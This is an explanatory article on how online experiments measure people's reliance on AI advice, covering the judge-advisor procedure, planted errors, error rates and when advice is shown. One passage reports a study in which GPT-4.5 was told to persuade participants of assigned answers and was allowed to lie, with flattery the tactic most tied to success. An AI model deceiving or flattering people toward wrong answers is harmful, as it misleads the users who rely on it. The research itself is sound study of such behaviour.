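# How randomised online experiments measure people's reliance on AI advice

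## What a reliance experiment measures

A reliance experiment measures how much an AI system's advice influences people's decisions. Researchers give participants a series of questions, show them advice from an AI system, and record how the advice changes their answers. Some of the advice is wrong, often because the researchers planted errors in it. Many of these studies run online. Participants answer the questions in a web browser for a small payment, and software randomly assigns each participant to one version of the task. Psychologists, economists and specialists in human–computer interaction use the method, mainly to find out whether people notice bad advice from an AI system.

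### One trial, step by step

Suppose a participant has to say whether Rome or New York is further north. The participant thinks of New York's winters and gives New York as the initial answer. The screen then shows an AI system's advice that Rome is further north. The participant answers again, and this final answer, Rome, is correct. Researchers call the question an item and one person's encounter with it a trial. The sequence of answer, advice and second answer is the judge-advisor procedure, in which the participant is the judge.

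If the researchers had recorded only the final answer, they would know that the participant agreed with the AI system but not why, since the participant may already have known the answer was Rome. Suppose 100 people take the item and 80 give Rome as their final answer. If 70 had picked Rome before they saw the advice and kept that answer, then 10 of the 30 who initially disagreed with the advice switched to Rome. If only 40 had picked Rome at the start and kept it, then 40 of 60 switched. In both cases 80% of final answers match the advice, but the advice had far more influence in the second. A person can switch to the advised answer only on a disagreement trial, one on which their initial answer differs from the advice.

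The initial answer also shows whether the person would have been right without advice. Two people can give the same wrong final answer when one abandoned a correct answer because of the AI system's advice and the other was already wrong and had the error confirmed by the system.

A participant who agreed with the advice from the start may become much more confident in their answer, but the two answers won't show this if the question is a choice between two cities. Numerical questions can record smaller changes, as when a person who guesses 40 sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 45. People also change their minds on a second look without any advice, and committing to a first answer may make them more reluctant to change it. A switch is therefore evidence of reliance, but researchers need further comparisons to estimate its size.

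### What random assignment adds

The most important of those comparisons is between arms, the groups to which researchers randomly assign participants. Because assignment is random, the arms differ at the outset only by chance, whether in knowledge, patience, suspicion of AI or traits nobody thought to measure. If their answers then differ by more than chance can explain, the cause must be something the researchers did differently in each arm. Random assignment does not make the participants representative of the public, and if the researchers treated two arms differently in several ways, it does not show which difference mattered.

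Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used this kind of comparison. Their participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and a chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. These effects are convincing, but they are averages over groups. A net gain of 20 points could mean that 20 people in every 100 moved to the better fund, or that 25 moved to it while five moved away. To know which happened, a researcher needs each person's initial choice, so many experiments combine random assignment with an answer given before the advice.

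### Reliance and trust

In this literature, reliance is behaviour in which the advice determines or shifts a person's answer. Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate their own trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure the two, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that either can occur without the other. A person may have little trust in a system but still have to use it, or may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, so its advice changes their answers very little.

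Some researchers call the attitude "perceived trust" and the behaviour "demonstrated trust", so the word "trust" in a title may refer to either. In the index-fund experiment, human advisers steered people less effectively than the chatbot did, and a press release from the University of Bayreuth (2026) calls this difference in influence a "difference in trust". It is safer to go by what the participants did than by the label.

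Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, measured both which kind of adviser people said they preferred and how much advice changed the same people's decisions. Their paper, in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, reached the press in November 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language news report *Ненавидите нейросети?*, more than 1,250 people took part in three experiments with real money at stake. Participants first said whether they would rather take financial advice from a human or an AI system, and most chose the human. They then studied some investment options and chose a provisional amount. Next, they were randomly assigned a human or AI adviser and could change the amount after seeing the recommendation. The difference between the two amounts measured the advice's influence. In all three experiments, AI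 advice influenced people about as much as human advice did.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a conference poster (Musso, 2023), reports two experiments of this design, probably two of the three. In the first, 138 people played 32 rounds each, and in the second, 578 people played 26. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human one), with 50 for indifference, and the average in the first experiment was 56.78. The average weight of advice, a measure of how far people move from their own figure towards the adviser's, was 0.43. At that weight, someone who had meant to invest £100 and was advised to invest £200 would invest £143. Musso found no difference between the human and the AI adviser on this measure in either experiment.

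The contrast between preference and behaviour is modest, because an average of 57, where 50 means indifference, is a mild preference that should not be expected to have a large effect. People who strongly preferred one kind of adviser did give more weight to that kind. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that none exists, especially with 138 people, though the same result in larger samples adds some support.

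Antipov reports that in one of the three experiments, people who trusted AI less were more inclined to choose a human adviser, but their low trust did not make them less responsive to AI advice. Musso explains the similar gap between preference and behaviour by saying that people compare two advisers when they state a preference, while participants in the investment game see one recommendation and only have to decide what to do with it. When Musso asked people whether they intended to take the advice, their answers predicted their behaviour better than their preferences had.

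Other experiments on financial advice fit this account. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people received recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants in one experiment could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. They apparently did not know what ChatGPT's advice would be like until they saw it.

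People can also rate AI advisers more highly than human ones without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Cheung (2026) had participants decide on a donation after a discussion with a chatbot or another person, or with no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Donations did not differ between the three conditions, although the ratings alone would have suggested that the chatbots were persuasive.

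Trust is still relevant to reliance. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, describes a Wharton School study that connects high trust with uncritical adoption of AI answers, including wrong ones. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones. Those with a more positive attitude to AI did worse, but only if their guidance came from an AI system. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts ran an investment task with 384 people. They favoured advice labelled as human over advice labelled as AI, but only when the advice was to invest less than they had planned.

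These results rule out using a trust questionnaire as a substitute for watching what people do. They also show only a correlation between trust and reliance, even though the experiment was randomised, because Musso and Kappes could assign participants an adviser at random but not a level of trust. People who trust AI may differ from people who do not in age, knowledge of the subject or effort on an online task, and any of these might affect how they treat advice.

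### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Musso and Kappes found that people moved 43% of the way towards the AI advice. They did not test whether the advice was accurate or profitable, so they cannot say whether people moved too far. Judging that requires an experiment whose advice can be marked as right or wrong.

Over-reliance is commonly defined as accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Raees and Papangelis favour defining appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly, which is a stricter standard than getting good results. If an AI system is right on 90 questions out of 100, a participant who accepts every answer without reading it scores 90%, perhaps far better than they would have done alone, and never under-relies. But they have not shown that they can tell right advice from wrong, so their reliance is not appropriate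 by this definition.

Researchers disagree about whether that verdict is fair. If the participant could not have spotted the ten errors, accepting everything may have been their best option, so a rival definition compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. Raees and Papangelis sort the studies in their review into three views of what appropriate reliance means, and no view has a majority. Two papers that both report "over-reliance" may therefore have counted different things.

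### From human advisers to chatbots

Researchers used this procedure to study advice from people before they applied it to AI. They usually trace it to a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley on what they called the judge-advisor system. One person, the judge, is responsible for the decision, and the advisers can only recommend, as when a manager consults staff. Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal published a long review of this research in 2006. One of the most consistent findings was that judges gave advice less weight than their own opinions, and often less than it deserved.

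The adviser need not be human, so when researchers became interested in how people work with machine-learning systems, they could keep the two answers and replace the adviser with a classifier. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Its advice is typically a single label, perhaps with a confidence score or a brief explanation, which suits a trial that lasts a few seconds. Psychologists had found people reluctant to use algorithms, particularly after seeing one make a mistake, and named this reluctance algorithm aversion. Much of the recent concern is that people rely too much on machine advice, although the consistent finding that they neglect human advice might have suggested they would neglect machine advice too.

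Chatbots now give advice in fluent prose on almost any subject, and participants can often ask for it or argue with it. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions designed so that the AI advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but hardly anyone did when AI advice was available, whether they had asked for it or it had appeared on the screen unrequested. They answered more questions than people without AI, were correct about a third as often, and were nearly twice as confident. The response options can determine which effects of advice a study finds. A trial that offers only Rome and New York could not show that people declined less often with AI advice, because everyone has to give an answer.

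### Current practice

Raees and Papangelis give the best recent account of how researchers run these studies. They searched two databases for work published since 2018 and kept 22 of the 729 results, all peer-reviewed papers that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Most of the 22 date from 2023 to 2025. Twenty used a sequential procedure, in which people answer in more than one step, and four used a concurrent one, in which the advice is shown from the start; some used both. Twenty of the 22 also asked participants for subjective ratings, such as trust.

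The figure of 20 out of 22 comes from a selected group of papers, so it may not match the share of all research on people and AI that takes an initial answer. Raees and Papangelis left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI system or switching, and the remaining papers were the most likely to need answers from both before and after the advice. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which excluded preprints, where much of the newest research on chatbots first appears. Results within this group were mixed: for common interventions meant to improve reliance, the reviewers count seven studies with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect.

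Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and only two used people with experience of the subject or of AI. Novices are cheap to recruit in large numbers, but their results are a limited guide to how, for example, a radiologist reads a scan with software she has used for years. She knows more than a novice about the scan and about where the software tends to fail.

The advice came from an actual AI system in 15 studies and from a simulated one in the other seven. Simulation usually means that the researchers made up the advice and presented it as a system's output. They can then control which answers are wrong and how often, and show every participant the same mistakes. However, people may find these made-up mistakes easier or harder to catch than the ones a real system makes.

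## Choosing the questions and planting wrong advice

A planted error is useful only if it could mislead someone. If an AI system tells participants that Paris is the capital of Germany, nearly all of them will ignore it, and the researchers will learn little about how much people rely on AI advice. Researchers therefore choose questions with the errors already in mind. Each question needs an answer they can check, a mix of people who get it right and people who get it wrong, and a wrong answer that is believable enough to give as advice.

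Advice planted as wrong can turn out to match an acceptable answer. Marcoccia and colleagues, whose participants rarely declined to answer once AI advice was available, asked about visual details in films. One question was about the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. The turtle has a green body and a brown shell that glows blue when it uses magic, so the researchers accepted green, brown or blue. But one of the three AI replies they had stored as wrong advice for this question was that the turtle is green. Another stored reply described the football team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham* as white with blue trim, and "white" was an acceptable answer. So the advice was not always wrong, but two replies out of 18 are too few to threaten the main result.

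Researchers need items that some people initially get right and others get wrong, so that they can measure both how readily people accept a correction and how well they resist an error. Suppose 200 people answer a two-option item, and the software then shows right advice to 100 of them and wrong advice to the other 100. If half of all initial answers are right, 50 people who started out wrong see right advice, and 50 who started out right see wrong advice. If 95% of initial answers are right, only five people can be corrected, and if 5% are right, only five can be misled. The advice contradicts the initial answer in 100 trials in all three cases, but in the last two, 95 of those trials are of one kind. Very easy items are also less useful because people who are certain of an answer hardly ever change it, whatever the advice.

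### Trying the items out first

Researchers find out how hard their questions are by norming them, which means giving them without advice to people like the eventual participants. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-option questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. They wanted questions that people often get wrong, feel unsure about and can argue over. Ninety undergraduates answered all 30 for course credit and rated their confidence in each answer. On average they got 47% right. Accuracy on individual questions ranged from 19% to 88%, and half the questions fell between 38% and 58%. The norms held up in the first two main experiments, where new participants from the same student pool averaged 49% on the same questions.

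The easiest question was whether a person is more likely to win the US Powerball lottery or to die on a one-mile drive to buy the ticket. Dying is more likely. The hardest was what happens to the water level in a swimming pool when someone drops a rock from a floating canoe into the water. The level falls, though most people say it rises. In the canoe, the rock pushes aside its own weight of water, but on the bottom it pushes aside only its own volume, which is a smaller amount of water.

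Guessing on a two-option item would give 50% accuracy, so 19% on the canoe item means that most people held the same mistaken belief. Wrong advice on that item would match the answer of about four people in five, and right advice would have to overturn a firm intuition. An accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret, since everyone may be guessing, or half the people may be sure of each answer. The confidence ratings, which averaged 64%, help to tell these cases apart. With ninety people, the estimate for any one item is accurate only to within about ten percentage points either way.

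Even when the full list of questions is well balanced, the experiment may not be, because participants may get advice on only some of them. Jones and colleagues had each participant answer all 30 questions and then discuss five with a chatbot, chosen according to that person's answers and confidence. Their main tests used only the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been especially unsure about, and people tend to be unsure about the same things. One question, about whether a passenger at 30,000 feet could see both coasts of Ireland on a clear day, was the subject of 21 of the 120 final conversations in the first experiment and 31 of the 127 in the second. Several of the 30 questions were the subject of none. The researchers allowed for differences between questions in their statistical models, but the results still depend on fewer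 questions than the full list suggests.

The choice of questions also changed the results a great deal. In the second experiment, which ended on these low-confidence questions, the chatbot persuaded people to accept its answer about 89% of the time. The third experiment ended on the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence. The chatbot then persuaded 38% of people if it had been right in the earlier conversations and 48% if it had been wrong, a difference that chance could explain. These figures are for participants who did not learn the correct answers during the experiment. When two studies report different rates of following wrong advice, the difference may partly reflect the questions they used.

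### Where the wrong advice comes from

The most realistic errors are the ones a model makes by itself. Researchers ask a model a set of questions, then show participants both its right and wrong answers. This worked well when models were often wrong. The strongest models of late 2026 rarely make mistakes on standard questions, and if a model answers 98% of them correctly, a researcher needs about 500 questions to collect ten errors. Those ten will probably be unusual, because some will be on very obscure or badly worded questions, and in a few cases the model may be right and the answer key wrong.

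With a classifier, researchers can instead flip predictions, replacing "will repay" with "will not repay" on whichever trials they choose. This lets them set any error rate, however accurate the model is. But they may flip a prediction that no real system would get wrong, such as one for an applicant with a high income and no debts, which makes the error unusually easy to catch. Flipping also works better for bare labels than for prose, because changing "yes" to "no" at the top of a chatbot's reply leaves the reasons for "yes" underneath.

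Chatbot studies usually plant wrong advice by having a model argue for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to persuade the participant of an assigned answer, allowed it to lie and forbade it to change sides. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used a milder method. They asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, so that the two replies would have the same form. Better models make this approach easier because they can argue fluently for almost any answer.

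It is unclear whether people respond to arguments for deliberately wrong answers as they would to an ordinary mistake. A model told to persuade may use tactics that an ordinary wrong answer lacks, and flattery was the tactic most associated with success in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. But some false positions are hard to defend, and the chatbot could not always defend them coherently. The researchers suggest that AI systems might be more persuasive when their errors are inadvertent. Deliberate errors could therefore make people look more or less gullible than they are in ordinary use, and finding out which would require comparing the two kinds of error on the same items.

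The remaining approach is to look for questions that a model gets wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues reasoned that small visual details in films seldom appear in the text that language models learn from, so a model would tend to make up answers about them. They used six such questions and a fairly weak model, Step 3.5 Flash. Its replies variously identified the figurehead on the pirates' ship in *Asterix* as a boar, a crocodile or a wolf. In the first experiment, participants could query the model live. In the other four, the software showed them one of three stored replies at random.

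These are genuine model errors, so the researchers did not need to instruct the model to deceive. However, relying on such errors ties the experiment to a weak model and an unusual subject. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one, which asked what car a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right about the others. Repeating the study with a current model will require more obscure questions, which participants will know even less about.

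Participants answered each question once, in their own words. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. When no money depended on the answers, people without AI got 27.5% right and people with it got 9.2%. Copying the stored reply every time would have scored about 11%, if the markers accepted both replies that overlapped with a correct answer, so participants with AI did about as well as if they had simply copied. Average confidence, which one experiment measured, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. Paying participants for accuracy reduced these effects but did not remove them.

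Following good advice is sensible, so Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately made the advice wrong to rule out sensible delegation as an explanation. The wrong advice only partly rules this out, because participants did not see the model's name and could hardly have known it was weak. If their experience of chatbots was mostly good, deferring to this one may have seemed reasonable. The experiments do show that people replaced "I don't know" with answers that were nearly always false.

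### When the hard questions get the wrong advice

If the wrong advice comes from a real model's errors, it is concentrated on the hard and unusual questions, which people also tend to get wrong. A researcher who compares right-advice trials with wrong-advice trials is then also comparing easy questions with hard ones.

Suppose an experiment has one easy item and one hard item, and the participants ignore the advice completely. Ninety per cent of them get the easy item right and 40% get the hard one right, whatever the AI system recommends:

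| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy item | 90% correct | 90% correct |
| Hard item | 40% correct | 40% correct |

A real model would probably be right about the easy item and wrong about the hard one. The researcher would then see only the top-left and bottom-right cells, where people got 90% right with good advice and 40% with bad advice. The bad advice would seem to have lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, even though it had no effect.

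Researchers can avoid this by preparing both right and wrong advice for every item and having the software choose between them at random for each participant. Each item then appears with both kinds of advice. If the advice has no influence, accuracy averages 65% with either kind, and the false effect disappears. If it does influence people, the design also measures how much. Suppose accuracy on the easy item is 95% with right advice and 80% with wrong advice, and on the hard item 75% and 20%. A study of natural errors would compare the easy item with right advice (95%) to the hard item with wrong advice (20%) and report a gap of 75 points. The randomised study would find an average gap of 35 points, from 15 on the easy item and 55 on the hard one.

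Wrong advice that falls on hard items will seem more persuasive than it is, even if the experiment records people's initial answers, because people are less sure of themselves on hard items and change their minds more readily.

Randomising which questions get wrong advice has a drawback. In ordinary use, errors fall on the hard questions, but a randomised experiment puts half of its errors on easy ones, where people catch them. The experiment may therefore make people look better at spotting mistakes than they would be with a real system. Researchers can deal with this by reporting results separately for easy and hard questions, so that readers can give more weight to the questions a real system would be likely to get wrong.

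Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, randomised the advice in this way. Their Wharton School research is about "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in all, using seven problems from a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. One question in the list by Jones and colleagues is of the same type: a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, so when was the jar half full? The intuitive answer is day 5, but the correct answer is day 9. Participants with access to AI could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside each problem. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

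In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Because the same seven problems appeared in both versions, their difficulty cannot explain the gap. People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77% on average against 65%, although about half of its answers were wrong. The gap remained large in two further experiments, one with a 30-second time limit and the other with payment for correct answers and feedback on each answer.

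Shaw and Nave also report that people followed the wrong answer on 79.8% of the trials on which they consulted the chatbot. Some of them would have given that answer without any help, because it was also the one that first comes to mind. Participants also decided for themselves when to consult the chatbot, so these trials may include many on which they had no good idea of their own. A more cautious estimate uses the fall in accuracy across all trials with a wrong chatbot, from 45.8% to 31.5%, or about 14 points. People consulted the chatbot on 53% of those trials. If it had no effect on the others, it must have lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the trials where people consulted it, which is still a large effect but far smaller than 79.8%.

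### What randomising leaves unequal

Randomising makes the items the same for right and wrong advice, but it does not make the two kinds of advice equally believable. This shows clearly in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. They wrote 32 yes-or-no and two-way questions from books of surprising facts for children and tried them on 50 people. They then kept the 12 that fewer than half of those people answered correctly. For each one they prepared right and wrong answers from an imaginary AI system called Theta, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Each of the 308 participants answered eight questions and saw each of the eight kinds of reply once, in a random pairing with the questions. Half the replies were therefore wrong. Participants gave a single answer, after seeing Theta's reply, and the researchers measured how often it matched:

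| What the reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions, and they are surely right. When most people get a two-option question wrong, wrong advice matches what most of them already believe. Suppose unaided accuracy on the 12 questions averaged 40%. Then 60% of people would have given the wrong answer without advice, and wrong advice raised that share by 18 points, to 78%. Right advice raised the share giving the right answer by 27 points, from 40% to 67%. On that assumption, right advice had the greater influence, even though people agreed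 with it less often. The experiment cannot show which kind of advice moved people more, because it had neither initial answers nor a no-advice arm.

The other comparisons in the table are safer because they compare different forms of reply to the same questions. Explanations raised agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, which is what a designer would want.

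Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that come to about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory replies and 83.3% of the other wrong replies with explanations. Researchers who want realistic errors should leave such contradictions in, since real models make them, but those testing whether people can detect a false claim from its content alone need to remove them, or at least record which replies contain them.

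A chatbot that always disagrees with the participant creates a different problem, because on a two-option question its advice is right exactly when the participant's first answer was wrong. Jones and colleagues used this design in their final conversations. In the first two experiments, they chose at random whether the last question would be one the participant had got right or wrong, so about half the advice was right overall. But more people are wrong about the canoe question than about the lottery question, so the mix of questions differed between right and wrong advice. Jones and colleagues found no sign in these conversations that true advice was more persuasive than false advice, but this result depends on statistical adjustment for the questions as well as on random assignment.

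When a cue usually goes with better advice, researchers can isolate its effect by making the advice equally accurate with and without it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from a system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants could see whether the two sources agreed. The researchers chose cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time both when the sources agreed and when they conflicted. People who could see that the sources agreed still followed the advice more. Because the advice was equally accurate in both cases, this shows that the agreement itself persuaded them. It does not show that they were foolish, because outside the experiment a system is usually more reliable when its sources agree.

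### How often the advice should be wrong

Researchers must also decide how much of the advice will be wrong. Each rate below appears with the number of errors in a session of 40 trials and the score of a participant who accepts everything:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Errors in 40 trials | Score from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 0% |
| 50% | 20 | 50% |
| 25% | 10 | 75% |
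| 7.5% | 3 | 92.5% |

If all the advice is wrong, as in the film experiments, every trial tests whether people resist an error. This shows what can happen when a system fails. It cannot show whether having the system does more good than harm, or whether people can tell good advice from bad, since someone who rejected all advice on principle would appear to judge it perfectly. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI system is usually right.

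Making half the advice wrong gives equal numbers of right and wrong trials, which makes the comparison between them as precise as possible for a given number of participants. Kim and colleagues asked each person only eight questions and still observed four responses to wrong advice. But few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong half the time, and participants who notice the errors may become more suspicious than they would be at home. Participants do not always notice, however, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot that had been wrong every time lost influence only among people who learned the correct answers after each conversation.

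The error rate can also determine whether a study finds that AI advice helps or harms accuracy. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but people with the chatbot still got about 51% of the problems right, compared with 46% for people without it. This is because the correct answers raised accuracy by more than the wrong ones lowered it. If people had responded to each kind of answer as they did here, their accuracy would have been about 61% with a quarter of the answers wrong and 68% with 7.5% wrong, and the chatbot would have lowered average accuracy only if more than about 64% of its answers had been wrong.

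These projections assume that people treat each answer the same way however often the system errs, which is probably false. Someone who has seen 30 good answers in a row may stop checking, so people could be more likely to accept a wrong answer when errors are rare. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong cannot measure this effect. The used-car study's 25% error rate is closer to that of a moderately good classifier, but it is still high for a current chatbot on everyday questions.

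An error rate such as 7.5% comes closest to ordinary use and gives people a realistic reason to trust the system. However, a participant then sees only three errors in 40 trials. If 60% of initial answers are right, on average fewer than two of those errors will fall on questions where wrong advice could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers then need many more participants, and if everyone sees the same three errors, the result may depend on the peculiarities of those questions. Drawing each person's errors at random from a larger set avoids that. To test whether the rate itself matters, researchers can assign different rates to different arms and include a few identical errors in all of them. Any difference in how often people catch those errors then comes from the rest of the advice they saw.

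## When to ask for the first answer

Researchers can show the advice along with the question, or ask for an answer first and show the advice afterwards. This choice limits what they can compute, and it may also change how people respond to the advice. Studies use five arrangements:

| When the advice appears | What researchers can learn |
|---|---|
| With the question | How often answers match the advice, and how accurate they are |
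| After an initial answer, on every trial | Who changed their answer, in which direction, and whether they became more confident |
| In a later block, after initial answers to all the questions | The same, for questions chosen to suit each person's initial answers |
| When the participant asks for it | When people want advice, and how the offer of advice affects accuracy |
| Only when it contradicts the initial answer | How often people switch when contradicted, but not what agreeing advice does |

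### What an initial answer adds

A final answer may match the advice by coincidence, as in the example of Rome and New York. Raees and Papangelis make this objection to counting agreement. It applies equally to one analysis in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), which measures reliance by how similar a participant's response is to the advice. A no-advice arm shows how common such coincidences are, but not which people changed their minds.

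The same problem arises with numbers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 estimates that experts made from pathology images with an AI system's help. On average, the final estimate was 5.5 points higher when the expert's unaided estimate was 10 points higher, and 4.4 points higher when the system's estimate was 10 points higher. Without the unaided estimates, the system's influence would have looked larger than it was, because the experts and the system were judging the same images and would often have reached similar figures independently. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes the person's own prediction in its definition of reliance.

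The usual solution is the judge-advisor procedure, sometimes with extra steps. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 7 with each answer. Before giving the second answer, they had to pick out the features the AI system had highlighted, to check that they had read the advice.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gives another reason to ask first. People who see the advice at once have less incentive to engage with the question, so their over-reliance may be "artificially high". Whether it is artificial depends on the situation the study is meant to represent. Asking for an initial answer suits a study of students who try a problem before checking it with ChatGPT, but showing the advice with the question is more realistic for the many people who ask ChatGPT before trying anything.

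### Collecting all the first answers in advance

Jones and colleagues had to collect all 30 initial answers before the first conversation so that they could match the five discussed questions to each person's answers and confidence. This order also prevents advice on one question from influencing the initial answer to a later one.

The drawback is that people may change their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice, because more time and many other questions come between the two answers. Choosing questions by confidence makes this worse. In the first experiment, average confidence on the final question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after. Some of that rise would probably have happened without the conversation, because the lowest of a person's 30 ratings is likely to be lower than the rating they would give if asked again.

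Jones and colleagues allowed for chance switching by setting its probability at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is a person's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A person who is certain therefore never switches by chance, and one who has no idea switches half the time. This baseline averaged 40% on the final question, while the chatbot persuaded 79% of people, so about half of the switching exceeded chance. But the formula is an assumption about how people guess, and only a no-advice arm would show how often they switch without advice.

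### Advice on request

Some experiments let participants decide whether to see the advice, as Marcoccia and colleagues did with their film questions. This resembles ordinary chatbot use, but the people who ask for advice on a question are not a random sample of participants.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) show how misleading this can be in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. They ran three preregistered online experiments in which people living in Germany looked at two photographs of men's faces and decided whether both showed the same man. The advice came from a face-recognition model that was right on 37 of the 40 pairs in each block (92.5%). Participants knew that the model could be wrong but not how often, and they never learned whether their own answers were right. Each participant went through every condition, in varying order.

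In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs each. For half of the pairs, the advice appeared with the faces. For the other half, participants had to press a key to see it, which they did on 26.5% of those trials. They agreed with advice they had requested more often than with advice that appeared automatically, mainly when the advice was right. Asking for advice may make people more willing to follow it, but the next experiment suggests another explanation.

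In that experiment, 77 people always saw the advice and could request a similarity rating, which was the model's percentage score for how alike the two faces were. They asked for it on 12.6% of trials, and more often when the advice was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). This time, people who made a request agreed with the model less. Kokje and colleagues conclude that people ask for advice when they are undecided and for a rating when they already doubt the advice. In both experiments, then, a request mostly reflects the person's prior state of mind.

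It is safer to compare all the trials in one condition with all the trials in the other, whether or not people asked for advice. Compared this way, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions in either experiment. When the model was right, people in the first experiment were slightly more accurate if the advice was always on the screen, presumably because people who had to request advice often didn't when it would have helped.

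Researchers can also require people to complete a task to get the advice. In some rounds of the experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants had to type a code of four or six characters within ten seconds to see an AI system's recommendation. Those who tried and failed wanted the advice but had to answer without it, so researchers can separate wanting advice from having it. But slow typists may differ from fast ones, so it would be better to grant a random half of all requests.

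### Advice only on disagreement

When the advice matches a person's initial answer to a two-way question, they have little reason to change it, so some researchers leave matching advice out. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) had 216 people judge 40 cases each, half about heart disease and half about football results. In a trial run with ten students, nobody changed an answer that the advice supported. In the main experiment, 69% of initial answers matched the model's prediction. Participants saw advice only for the other 2,669 answers, and they changed 45% of those.

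Leaving out advice that agrees with a person's first answer saves time, but the experiment then cannot properly measure one effect of advice. *What's the Difference?* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work that agreeing advice makes people more certain of their first judgement, even if the judgement barely changes. Leaving out this advice did not remove the effect from Kornowicz and Thommes's experiment, because they told participants how the system worked, and anyone who saw no advice could infer that the model agreed with them.

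The third experiment by Kokje and colleagues compared this arrangement with showing the advice from the start. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the advice beside the faces, and 40 in which they answered first and saw the advice only if it contradicted them. After a contradiction, they switched 43.6% of the time. The percentages in the paper imply these counts:

| | Model right (3,182 trials) | Model wrong (258 trials) |
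|---|---|---|
| **Advice beside the faces** | | |
| Answers that matched the model | 2,990 (94.0%) | 73 (28.3%) |
| **Advice only after a contradicting answer** | | |
| Initial answers that matched the model | 2,844 (89.4%) | 66 (25.6%) |
| Switches to the model's answer, out of all contradictions | 200 of 338 (59.2%) | 31 of 192 (16.1%) |
| Final answers that matched the model | 3,044 (95.7%) | 97 (37.6%) |

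When people saw advice only after giving an answer that it contradicted, they followed it less, whether it was correct (59% versus 94%) or wrong (16% versus 28%). The difference was statistically significant only for correct advice. Kokje and colleagues take this as a sign that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

However, the percentages count different things. With the advice beside the faces, the 94% includes everyone who would have given the model's answer anyway. When people saw the advice only if it contradicted their first answer, they could agree with the model only by changing their minds. Kokje and colleagues acknowledge that agreement was higher in this second condition once the matching first answers are included. Counting this way reverses the headline result, because people missed less of the right advice and ended up sharing more of the model's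 mistakes.

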